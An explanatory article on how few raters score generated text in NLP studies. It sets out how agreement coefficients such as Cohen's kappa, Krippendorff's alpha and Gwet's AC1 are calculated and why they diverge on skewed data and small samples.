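# Agreement between few raters in human evaluation of generated text, and the effect of screening the raters

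## How people are asked to rate generated text, and how small the panels are

In a human evaluation of generated text, researchers show people samples of a computer program's output and ask them to judge how well it is written. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such programs, use human evaluation for summaries, translations, stories, chatbot replies and answers to questions. The cheaper alternative is an automatic metric such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. But this overlap can be high for a bad summary and low for a good one that is worded differently. For that reason, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, advised researchers to run a human evaluation whenever they can.

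In a typical study, two or three people score one or two hundred outputs. Authors then report an agreement coefficient, which measures how far the raters gave the same scores to the same outputs, usually with a correction for chance. Authors offer this coefficient as evidence that readers can trust the scores.

### The parts of an evaluation

A small invented study will serve as the example from here on. A team has built a summarizer, B, and wants to know whether it beats an older one, A. The team runs both systems on 100 news articles, which yields 200 summaries. Each summary is an item, the unit that people judge. A panel of three raters reads every article and scores both of its summaries for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, producing 600 scores, 300 for each system. The scores average 3.6 for A and 3.8 for B, so the team reports that B writes more coherent summaries.

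Real studies follow the same plan, often on a larger scale. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 summarizers from 2017 to 2019, each run on the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5, according to *WIDAR* (2022), a paper on an automatic metric that uses the data.

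Those raters gave each summary four scores, for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), which had a language model score the same summaries, defines these criteria. Relevance is how well the summary captures the key points of the article and leaves out the rest. Consistency, which other papers call faithfulness, is whether the summary's facts match the article's. Fluency is the quality of the grammar and wording in individual sentences, and coherence is how well the sentences fit together. A summary can do well on one criterion and badly on another, for example when a sentence is fluent but false.

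Other studies use different criteria, or use the same words for different things. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 and found 204 names for aspects of quality, which they grouped into 71 distinct criteria by what the papers seemed to measure. The grouping took some guesswork, because the papers did not define the criterion for 279 of their 478 evaluations and did not give the question that raters answered for 311.

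All of these criteria are intrinsic, meaning they concern the text itself. An extrinsic evaluation tests whether the text achieves its purpose, for instance whether doctors who read a generated report make better decisions. Such evaluations cost more and are rare. Van der Lee's team found them in 3% of the 2018 papers they surveyed, while an earlier survey of papers from 2005 to 2014 found them in nearly a quarter.

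Raters can also compare two outputs instead of scoring each one. The item is then a pair, and the rater picks the better text or declares a tie. Direct scoring was more common in the older literature. Howcroft and colleagues counted 207 evaluations that used it and 72 that asked for a relative judgment. With pairwise choices, raters don't have to decide what a 3 means, but a study that compares more than a few systems needs many more judgments.

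The last step is to turn the judgments into a result. With scores, the standard protocol is to average over the raters and rank the systems by their averages. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, showed that this protocol makes assumptions about raters that often fail, and that with rating scales the averages can reverse the raters' true preference. An average treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Suppose all of system A's summaries get a 3, while half of system B's get a 5 and half get a 2. B ranks higher, with an average of 3.5 to A's 3.0, but a reader who cannot use a summary that deserves a 2 might well prefer A.

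### Three numbers that can each be small

"A small human evaluation" may mean one with few raters, few items, or few items scored by more than one rater. The result depends heavily on the raters' individual tastes when there are few of them, and on which articles the team happened to pick when there are few items. The number of items scored by more than one rater, called the overlap, matters mainly for the agreement coefficient, because raters can only be compared on items they have both scored.

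In the example, all three raters score all 200 summaries. Van der Lee and colleagues found the same complete overlap in 83% of the 2018 papers that gave the relevant figures. Because reading is slow, the team could save money by having all three raters score the same 20 summaries and dividing the other 180 among them, so that each rater reads 80 summaries instead of 200. The averages for A and B would still cover 200 items, but the agreement coefficient would be based on only 20. A reader could not tell this from a report that gave only "three raters, 200 summaries, moderate agreement".

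A large panel can also leave few raters for each item. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) used 428 raters to compare pairs of user interfaces (not plain text, though the procedure is the same), with three raters judging each pair and the majority deciding. A panel of that size limits how much any one person's quirks affect the overall result, but the verdict on a single pair still depends on three votes.

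### Reliability, validity and the gold answer

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would give the same result with other raters or on another occasion. For example, B's lead of 0.2 is reliable if it would hold when the team hired three new people next month. Agreement within the first panel is only partial evidence of this. The three raters worked from the same instructions on the same articles, and perhaps in the same laboratory, so they may share habits that a new panel would lack.

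Validity is how far the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. Suppose the form asks about coherence, but all three raters reward length. They will agree with one another, and a second panel with the same habit will agree with them, so the scores are reliable even though they measure length. Unclear criteria make this kind of failure more likely, even when the question sounds factual. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues surveyed 64 studies in which people looked for hallucinations (statements that a model made up) and found that the studies varied substantially in how they defined the word and ran the evaluation.

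A third way to check scores is to compare them with a gold answer, the answer that the authors or their experts treat as correct. Fabbri's team printed average scores from both groups of raters for some of the same summaries. Three of these summaries concern a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace:

| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowd |
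|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obvious fault | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Claims that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Contains the phrase "camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The experts' averages range from 1.7 to 5.0 and are low on the qualities where a summary is faulty. The crowd workers' averages stay between 2.8 and 3.8, and they rated the summary with the manhole-cover error higher on consistency than one the experts found free of factual errors. Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the contrast, so the table doesn't show how often it occurs. The averages also don't show how closely the crowd workers agreed with each other, since five people who gave nearly everything a 3 would agree very well.

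If the summaries are for the general public, it is not obvious that experts' ratings of coherence should be the gold answer. Raters can check consistency against the article, which either supports a claim or does not, but coherence is a matter of opinion. Van der Lee's team cite evidence from 1997 that expert judgments predict those of ordinary readers only to a limited extent. A gold answer may also come from a panel no bigger than the one in the example. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which tests language models as judges of text, uses the mean of three human raters' SummEval scores as the gold score for each summary.

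How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. A team might label single items, for example to leave a summary that gets a 2 for consistency out of the training data. Each label in the example rests on three scores, so one careless rater can change it considerably. If the team ranks systems instead, it compares two averages of 300 scores each. Many careless errors cancel out over that many scores, but errors that favor one system, such as a shared taste for length, do not. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Owczarzak and colleagues in which the ranking of summarization systems held up when raters were inconsistent, but the ranking of individual summaries did not. Summarizers have changed a great deal since 2012, and two current systems may be much closer in quality, so the result may not hold for them.

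### What recent papers report

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, July 2026) is the most complete survey of current practice. It began with 9,172 papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. A keyword search for long-form generation (summaries, dialogue, stories and the like, but not translation or code) left 8,408. Three language models then voted on whether each paper studied such a task and whether people had evaluated the output, which left 1,891. The team selected 356 of these from the 2024 and 2025 conferences, read them by hand, and found that 284 qualified.

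Five readers checked the 284 papers against a list of 37 questions. They gave credit for any information on a question, however little. If a paper contained several human evaluations, they assessed only the first.

| What the papers reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of raters | stated in 77% of papers; median 3 |
| Panels of three raters | 32% of the papers that stated a number |
| Panels of two raters | 20% of the papers that stated a number |
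| Number of items | stated in 85% of papers; median 170, range 10 to 23,040 |
| An agreement figure | 51% of papers with more than one rater; 46% of all papers |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | stated in 17% of papers; median 190 |
| Filtering of the collected data | 6% of papers |
| Any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings | 22% of papers |
| Power analysis | none |

The invented study, with its three raters and 200 summaries, is if anything slightly larger than the norm. A power analysis is a calculation, made before a study, of how much data the team needs for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. None of the papers used one, so the usual three raters and 170 items are only a custom. Fewer than one paper in ten gave a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval for its human scores, so readers mostly cannot work out afterwards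 whether there was enough data.

The median overlap used to calculate agreement (190 items) is larger than the median number of items overall (170) because the two medians come from different sets of papers. Within a single study, the overlap cannot exceed the number of items. The few authors who state their overlap may well be those who had a large one, and for most published coefficients the overlap is unknown.

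The 6% for filtering covers attention checks (items that a rater who is reading can hardly get wrong), the removal of outliers and similar steps. The 22% is a looser category that includes training, a test before the work begins, pilot studies and keeping only the items on which all raters agreed, which automatically raises agreement. Both figures count only what was reported, and some teams surely screened their raters without reporting it.

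A second audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such figures are uncertain. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. By its count, 24% of the tasks from 2022 onward involved some filtering or quality control after collection, four times the share in the survey by Mei and colleagues. Its definition is broader, and its sample includes dataset building, which authors document more carefully than model evaluation. But papers describe quality control so vaguely that careful readers disagree on whether there was any. Two team members who coded a set of papers by hand gave the same answer on this point only 66% of the time, for a coefficient of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

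Mei and colleagues also had a small overlap when they checked their own agreement, using only five papers. On those papers, their readers matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time. As a safeguard, one lead author rechecked 105 of the papers that others had coded.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that crowd workers did 47% of the tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 but 25% in papers from 2022 to 2025, while the share of tasks with highly specialized raters rose from 19% to 37%. Reports of rater training stayed uncommon, at 19% of tasks over the whole period.

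Panels used to be slightly larger, though they judged fewer items. In the 2018 papers that van der Lee and colleagues surveyed, the median was four raters and 100 items. The reporting of agreement has changed more, from 12.5% of those papers to nearly half of the more recent ones. The two surveys cover different conferences and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the increase is probably real.

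Many researchers now have a language model score the outputs and use human panels to check its scores. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used language-model judges and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% checked the judge against people. In these checks, the human scores are treated as correct, so a fault in a panel of three can affect every later study that relies on the judge. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used human scores in this way.

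When a paper reports that three raters scored 170 outputs with "moderate agreement", readers need to know what a coefficient from so small a panel can show about the scores and about the claim that one system beats another. If the researchers tested their raters and dropped some of them, readers also need to know whether this changed the agreement, the correctness of the scores, or the conclusion about the systems.

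## How agreement coefficients are calculated, and why they give different answers

"Moderate agreement" can refer to any of half a dozen coefficients, which may range from 0.3 to 0.9 on the same set of judgments. Each is based on how often the raters gave the same answer. They differ in how much of that agreement they attribute to chance and in whether they count near misses as partial agreement.

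The arithmetic is easiest to follow when raters only accept or reject. Suppose two raters read the same 100 outputs, with these results:

| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 accepts | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater 1 rejects | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the raters gave the same answer, here 92 out of 100, or 0.92. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why it is hard to compare between studies. First, chance agreement depends on the number of options. People who answer at random agree half the time if there are two options and a third of the time if there are three. Second, chance agreement depends on how common each answer is. If both raters accepted 94% of outputs at random, without reading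 any, they would still agree on about 89%.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for both. With Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance, and the numerator is the agreement above chance that the raters reached. Cohen calculated Ae from each rater's own acceptance rate, assuming that the two raters decide independently. In the example, both would then accept an output with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 and both would reject it with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. Ae is the sum, 0.8872. Kappa is therefore 0.0328 / 0.1128, or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected from independent raters, and a negative value means less than that.

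An older coefficient, S, assumes that raters acting by chance would use all the options equally often. With two options, Ae is 0.5, so S is 0.84 in the example. Artstein and Poesio object that a study's designers could raise S just by adding options that nobody uses.

### Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa

Scott's pi (1955) uses the same formula as kappa but calculates Ae from the pooled answers of both raters, as if anyone answering by chance would follow the pooled proportions. Both raters in the example accept 94 outputs, so the pooled rate is also 94% and pi equals kappa.

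Pi and kappa differ when one rater is stricter. Suppose the raters still disagree on eight outputs, but rater 2 rejects all eight. Rater 1 now accepts 98 outputs and rater 2 accepts 90. The pooled rate is still 94%, so pi stays at 0.29. Cohen's Ae falls to 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884, and kappa rises to 0.31. Because Cohen's Ae uses each rater's own acceptance rate, a difference in strictness lowers it, which partly offsets the effect on kappa of the disagreement that difference causes.

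Artstein and Poesio recommend pi, or a closely related coefficient, for measuring reliability, because a new panel could have different habits and any disagreement makes the result harder to reproduce. They consider kappa useful for judging how far to trust the items on which two particular people agree. If an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one both say "buy", the advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists. In practice, the difference between pi and kappa is usually small, and it shrinks as the panel grows.

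Fleiss' kappa (1971) handles three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. In a 2–1 vote, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. Suppose three raters judge the 100 outputs. All three accept 86, all three reject 2, and a single rater rejects each of the other 12. Observed agreement is (88 + 12 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.92. The raters rejected outputs in 18 of 300 judgments, or 6%, so Ae is again 0.8872 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.29.

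The name "Fleiss' kappa" is misleading, since Fleiss extended Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio trace much of the confusion in NLP to this. The "kappa" that became standard in the field after a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta was in effect Fleiss' version. In a paper with three raters, "kappa" may mean Fleiss' kappa or the average of Cohen's kappa over the three pairs of raters.

### Weighted kappa

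None of these coefficients uses the order of a scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, they count a 4 against a 5 as the same failure as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives each disagreement a penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Linear weights make the penalty proportional to the distance between the two scores, and quadratic weights make it proportional to the square of that distance. Suppose one rater gives five summaries the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other gives them 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. They agree on three summaries and differ by one point on the other two. Plain kappa is 0.50, linear weighted kappa is 0.71 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.86. A paper that reports weighted kappa therefore needs to state which weights it used.

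### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis (the systematic coding of newspapers, interviews and similar material), copes with any number of raters, with missing scores and with several kinds of scale. It measures disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between two scores for the same item. De is the average distance between any two scores in the data, whichever items they belong to. Alpha is 0 when scores for the same item differ, on average, as much as scores across the whole data set.

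A small case shows the steps. Three raters score four summaries, and one score is missing:

| Summary | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | missing |
| Fourth | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The next step is a coincidence table, which counts how often each pair of scores was given to the same summary. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. Each count is divided by one less than the number of scores on that summary, so that summaries with many raters don't dominate. A summary with only one score is left out because it has no pairs.

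| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The entries add up to 11, the number of scores. Agreements lie on the diagonal and disagreements off it. What the disagreements cost depends on the distance function:

- With the nominal distance, any two different scores are 1 apart. Six of the 11 entries are off the diagonal, so Do is 0.545. Among all possible pairs of the 11 scores, 82% differ, so De is 0.818 and alpha is 0.33.
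- With the interval distance, the cost is the squared difference. Every disagreement here is a single point, so Do stays at 0.545. But the pairs in De include 2 against 5, which costs 9, and De rises to 2.51. Alpha is 0.78.
- With the ordinal distance, the cost depends on how many of the scores in the data lie between the two values. Alpha is 0.79.

The same 11 scores thus give an alpha of 0.33 or 0.78, depending on a choice that a paper can easily leave out.

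For yes-or-no judgments, the table reduces to two formulas. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive text from documents, gives both. An item judged by *m* people, of whom *a* said yes and *b* said no, contributes 2*ab*/(*m* − 1). The observed disagreement, Do, is the sum of these contributions divided by *n*, the total number of judgments. The expected disagreement, De, is 2*AB*/(*n*(*n* − 1)), where *A* and *B* are the total numbers of yes and no judgments. In the example with 100 outputs, Do is 16/200 = 0.08, De is 2 × 188 × 12 / (200 × 199) = 0.1134, and alpha is 0.294.

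That is slightly more than pi, which is 0.291. Scott's Ae allows a judgment to pair with itself, while alpha draws two separate judgments, so alpha's expected disagreement is larger by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1). For two raters and complete nominal data, it follows that:

alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / *n*

The same relation holds between alpha and Fleiss' kappa when a larger panel judges every item. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing a coefficient, makes the common mistake of stating that alpha is equivalent to Cohen's kappa with two raters and complete nominal data. In the version of the example with one strict rater, alpha is still 0.294 but kappa is 0.310. The gap between alpha and pi is negligible with 200 judgments, but two raters with 20 shared items produce only 40, and a pi of 0.29 then corresponds to an alpha of 0.31.

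### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1 in the early 2000s as an alternative to kappa. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* calls it "paradox-resistant"; the paradox is that kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. AC1 has the same formula as kappa but calculates Ae, the agreement expected by chance, differently.

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains the reasoning behind AC1's chance term. Gwet assumed that raters know the right answer for some items and toss a fair coin for the rest. He counted agreement as chance agreement if at least one rater tossed a coin. Raters agree on such items half the time, so the chance term is half the share of items where at least one rater guesses.

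Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimated it from the pooled acceptance rate *p*. An even split between accepting and rejecting may be a sign of guessing, while near-unanimous acceptance suggests that raters knew the answer. The estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when *p* is one half and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Half of this estimate is the chance term, 2*p*(1 − *p*). In the example, the chance term is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or 0.91.

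With *q* categories, the chance term is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the categories, divided by *q* − 1. AC2 extends the idea to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses in both the observed agreement and the chance term. Its chance term is the same sum of *p*(1 − *p*), multiplied by the total of all the credits in the *q*-by-*q* table and divided by *q*(*q* − 1).

### The intraclass correlation for a single rater

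The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats scores as numbers and asks how much of their variation comes from real differences between the items. One common form is:

ICC = (variance between items) / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Three of the variants that James lists measure the reliability of one rater's score. ICC(1,1) is for studies in which each item has its own random set of raters, so differences in strictness are mixed in with the leftover variance. ICC(2,1), the form above, is for a panel that scores every item and represents a wider population of raters. ICC(3,1) leaves out the variance between raters and measures only consistency. If one rater gives three summaries 5, 4 and 3 and the other gives them 4, 3 and 2, ICC(3,1) is 1 and ICC(2,1) is 0.67. If a paper reports only "ICC", readers can't tell which variant it used, or whether the figure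 is for one rater or for the panel's average, which is higher and measures something different.

Alpha with the interval distance is closely related to ICC(1,1). *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a paper on software for the coefficient, derives this form of alpha from the same one-way analysis of variance that underlies ICC(1,1).

The next table shows which data each coefficient accepts. It largely follows James.

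| Coefficient | More than two raters | Missing scores | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | by averaging over pairs | by using the pairs that exist | ignores the order |
| Cohen's kappa | no, though extensions exist | no | ignores the order |
| Scott's pi | no | no | ignores the order |
| Fleiss' kappa | yes | no: every item needs the same number of scores | ignores the order |
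| Weighted kappa | no | no | yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | yes | yes | yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | yes | yes | ignores the order |
| Gwet's AC2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Single-rater ICC | yes | yes, with suitable software | treats scores as numbers |

For the three raters who score 200 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, the natural choices are alpha with an ordinal or interval distance, AC2 and ICC(2,1). Fleiss' kappa can also be calculated from these scores, but it would treat a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement.

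### Why kappa can fall as systems improve

Kappa in the example is low because both raters accept nearly everything. Suppose they judged a weaker system instead, with 46 joint acceptances, 46 joint rejections and the same eight splits:

| | 90 accepted by both, 2 rejected by both | 46 accepted by both, 46 rejected by both |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| S | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
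| Scott's pi | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

This is the prevalence problem: coefficients depend on how common each answer is as well as on how often raters agree. It matters for generated text because better systems produce fewer outputs that deserve rejection. Imagine two raters who each misjudge 4% of outputs, independently of one another and whatever the output. Their expected agreement is always 0.92, but the coefficients move as the system improves:

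| Share of outputs that are good | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.18 | 0.92 |

Kappa can fall from 0.85 in an old paper to 0.18 in a new one because almost all the newer text is good, even if raters make exactly as many mistakes as before. Real raters probably do make more, since the faults in good text are harder to spot. Kappa then falls for both reasons, and the coefficient alone does not show how much each contributes. ICC has a similar weakness. If every summary deserves a 4 or a 5, there is little variance between items, and even small differences between raters can lower ICC substantially.

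*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Two people checked the output of question-answering systems that look up passages in a document before answering. For a system that answered questions about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the raters judged whether the retrieved passages supported each of 30 statements. One rater said yes to all 30 and the other to 29. They agreed on 96.7% of the statements and AC1 was 0.966, but kappa was 0.

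Kappa must be 0 here because one rater accepted every statement. The observed agreement is then the share of statements the other rater accepted, 29/30, and the agreement expected by chance, Ae, is the same. If the other rater had rejected 15 statements, observed agreement would have dropped to 50% and kappa would still be 0. For another question, both raters gave every answer full marks on two of the three documents. Observed agreement and Ae are both 1 for those documents, so kappa is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

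The same two people had a much higher kappa when both answers were common. When they judged whether retrieved passages were useful, they agreed on 95.3% of 150 passages from *Alice*, with a kappa of 0.89. When they judged whether statements in the answers to anatomy questions had support, nearly all of them did, and the two agreed on 95.4% of 131 statements, with a kappa of 0.60.

### The dispute over skewed data

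Many researchers respond to this problem by switching to AC1 or AC2. For *Beyond Factual QA*, Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked three raters in each of four languages to score 240 generated questions and answers. They chose AC2 over alpha, arguing that alpha can mislead when scores are skewed. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which analyzes social media comments about harms from AI, reports both kappa and AC1. Kappa drops to 0 where one rater used only the common answer, and the paper relies on AC1 and percentage agreement to conclude that its raters were reliable.

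The case for AC1 is partly intuitive, since a kappa of 0 is a strange summary of two raters who differed on one statement in 30. Gwet attributes the problem to how kappa calculates expected agreement, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains. When nearly all outputs are good, careful raters accept nearly all of them, and kappa counts most of that agreement as chance. AC1's chance term never exceeds 0.5. AC1 may also vary less from sample to sample. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less than several versions of kappa when more than two raters made yes-or-no judgments.

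Vach and Gerke object to AC1's model of chance, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the probability that two independent raters with acceptance rate *p* will *disagree*. It gets smaller as answers become more skewed, while agreement by luck becomes more likely. AC1 can therefore be high even when the raters' answers are unrelated. In the example, two people who each accepted 94 outputs at random would have an expected AC1 of 0.87, not far below the actual raters' 0.91, and an expected kappa of 0.

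AC1 can be high even when two raters agree as little as their acceptance rates allow. Vach and Gerke give an example in which each rater accepts 90% of items and the two never reject the same item. The raters agree on 80% of items, the lowest possible share, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

Artstein and Poesio had already defended low kappas on skewed data. They argue that raters are reliable only if they can tell the categories apart, and that when one category is rare, the test is whether they agree on the rare one. When two raters use the rare category equally often, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare-category items that the other rater also put there. In the example, the raters rejected six outputs each and had two of those in common, so the share is 0.33, and kappa is 0.29.

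In later work, Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belong to passages that rename a gene. If two people each marked 200 words and symbols, with none in common, they would still agree on about 98% of the text. Kappa would be about −0.01, but AC1 would be about 0.98.

Gwet's model seems weakest in how it estimates guessing. The estimate is high when ratings are split evenly between good and bad, even though two perfect raters would produce that split on a set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs. It is low when raters accept nearly everything, even if they do so without reading. AC1 therefore offers little protection against careless approval, a likely kind of carelessness when most outputs are good. On very skewed data, AC1 also stays close to percentage agreement (0.91 against 0.92 in the example), so it adds little information.

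Kappa still has a real limitation, since in the *Alice* data it depends on one disputed statement. Its value of 0 therefore doesn't show that the raters were unreliable. The AC1 of 0.966 doesn't show that they could recognize an unsupported statement either, because the sample had almost none. Rehman and colleagues conclude that the raters applied the instructions consistently, but their figures for this question can't show whether that holds for unsupported statements.

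Which coefficient is more informative depends on how the judgments will be used. Rehman and colleagues also compared the two people with a language model that judged the same statements. On a policy document, the model and the people agreed on about 93% of 175 statements, with an AC1 of 0.93 and a kappa of −0.01. The 93% is reassuring if the aim is to estimate what share of statements have support, but kappa is the better guide for catching unsupported statements, because the model and the people seldom marked the same ones as unsupported.

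Reporting agreement separately for each answer avoids much of the argument. In the example with 100 outputs, the raters gave 188 acceptances, and 180 of those (96%) matched the other rater's answer. They gave 12 rejections, and 4 of those (33%) matched. Menzner and Leidner recommend reporting these figures along with the raw agreement and the share of each answer. They also advise researchers to choose the main coefficient in advance and report at least one other, to check how much the result depends on the choice.

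The advice is easy to follow because a free R package computes percentage agreement, kappa, pi, AC1 and alpha from a single table. This also makes it easy to pick the most flattering number afterwards. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of reasoning that a system extracted from court decisions, at least reports the conflicting results. Nearly all of its scores were at one end of the scale. Its main text reports AC2, and its appendix reports weighted kappa and an ICC, which by its own account give "a substantially different picture".

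### Where the verbal labels come from

Labels such as "moderate" mostly come from a scale for kappa that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values up to 0 poor, then slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They offered the scale as a useful guideline but acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out.

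Krippendorff's cut-offs, which are for alpha, are stricter. In 1980 he suggested that values above 0.8 were good and that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. Carletta's 1996 paper introduced these cut-offs to NLP. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff had described the lower limit as "highly tentative and cautious", and by 2004 he regarded even 0.8 as a low standard. They call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art".

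Kappa and alpha are almost the same when the data are nominal and complete and the raters are equally strict, but the two conventions for interpreting them still conflict. A value of 0.65 counts as "substantial" agreement under Landis and Koch's convention and is too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's. A tiny difference between formulas can also decide whether a result passes a sharp cut-off. Artstein and Poesio built a set of 100 judgments for which kappa is 0.801 and pi is 0.7995, so only kappa passes the 0.8 mark. It took them many attempts, which suggests that such cases are rare.

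Applying the Landis and Koch labels to a different kind of coefficient does more harm. In the example, the same 100 pairs of judgments give a kappa of 0.29, which is "fair", and an AC1 of 0.91, which would be "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke argue against using the scale for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. Vach and Gerke trace the practice to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote. The practice continues in *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well models locate events in videos. Two raters there agreed on 91% of quality checks, most of which ended in "acceptable", and the paper cites Landis and Koch to call an AC1 of 0.879 "substantial to near-perfect".

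A label such as "moderate" can also be wrong by the scale it comes from. Bhalerao and colleagues describe AC2 values between 0.35 and 0.39 as moderate, but Landis and Koch used that word only for kappas above 0.40. Averages can also hide large differences between languages. Across the four languages that Bhalerao and colleagues studied, AC2 ranged from 0.26 for Hindi to 0.67 for Romanian.

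## How uncertain a coefficient is when raters and items are few

Suppose two raters judge 50 outputs and their kappa is 0.50. On another 50 outputs from the same system, the same raters might reach 0.38 or 0.61 by chance. The reported coefficient estimates the value they would reach over an unlimited supply of similar outputs, and 50 outputs give only a rough estimate. James considers it essential to report a confidence interval with every agreement coefficient, but Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, found no interval in 18 of 52 articles that reported a kappa or an alpha in five leading epidemiology journals.

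### The standard error of kappa

For two raters and *N* items, an approximate standard error is:

standard error of kappa = √(Ao(1 − Ao) / *N*) / (1 − Ae)

The square root is the standard error of the percentage agreement, and dividing by 1 − Ae converts it to kappa's scale. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Suppose the raters agree on 75% of items and chance agreement is 50%, so that kappa is 0.50:

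| Items | Standard error | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 190 | 0.06 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 800 | 0.03 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

With 20 items, the interval runs from "slight" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Even with 190 items, the median overlap in the survey by Mei and colleagues, it extends from "fair" to "substantial". Halving the margin requires four times as many items. *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests in infants, applied the same formula to 232 recordings and obtained margins of 0.06 to 0.12 on either side of kappa.

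The formula treats Ae as a known constant, although researchers estimate it from the same judgments. This doesn't distort the figures in the table if both raters split their answers evenly, but it matters when one answer is rare. In the earlier example, where two raters each accepted 94 of 100 outputs and kappa was 0.29, the formula gives a standard error of 0.24. A fuller formula, which Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969, gives a standard error of 0.18 and an interval of −0.07 to 0.65. Even 92% agreement on 100 items is therefore compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

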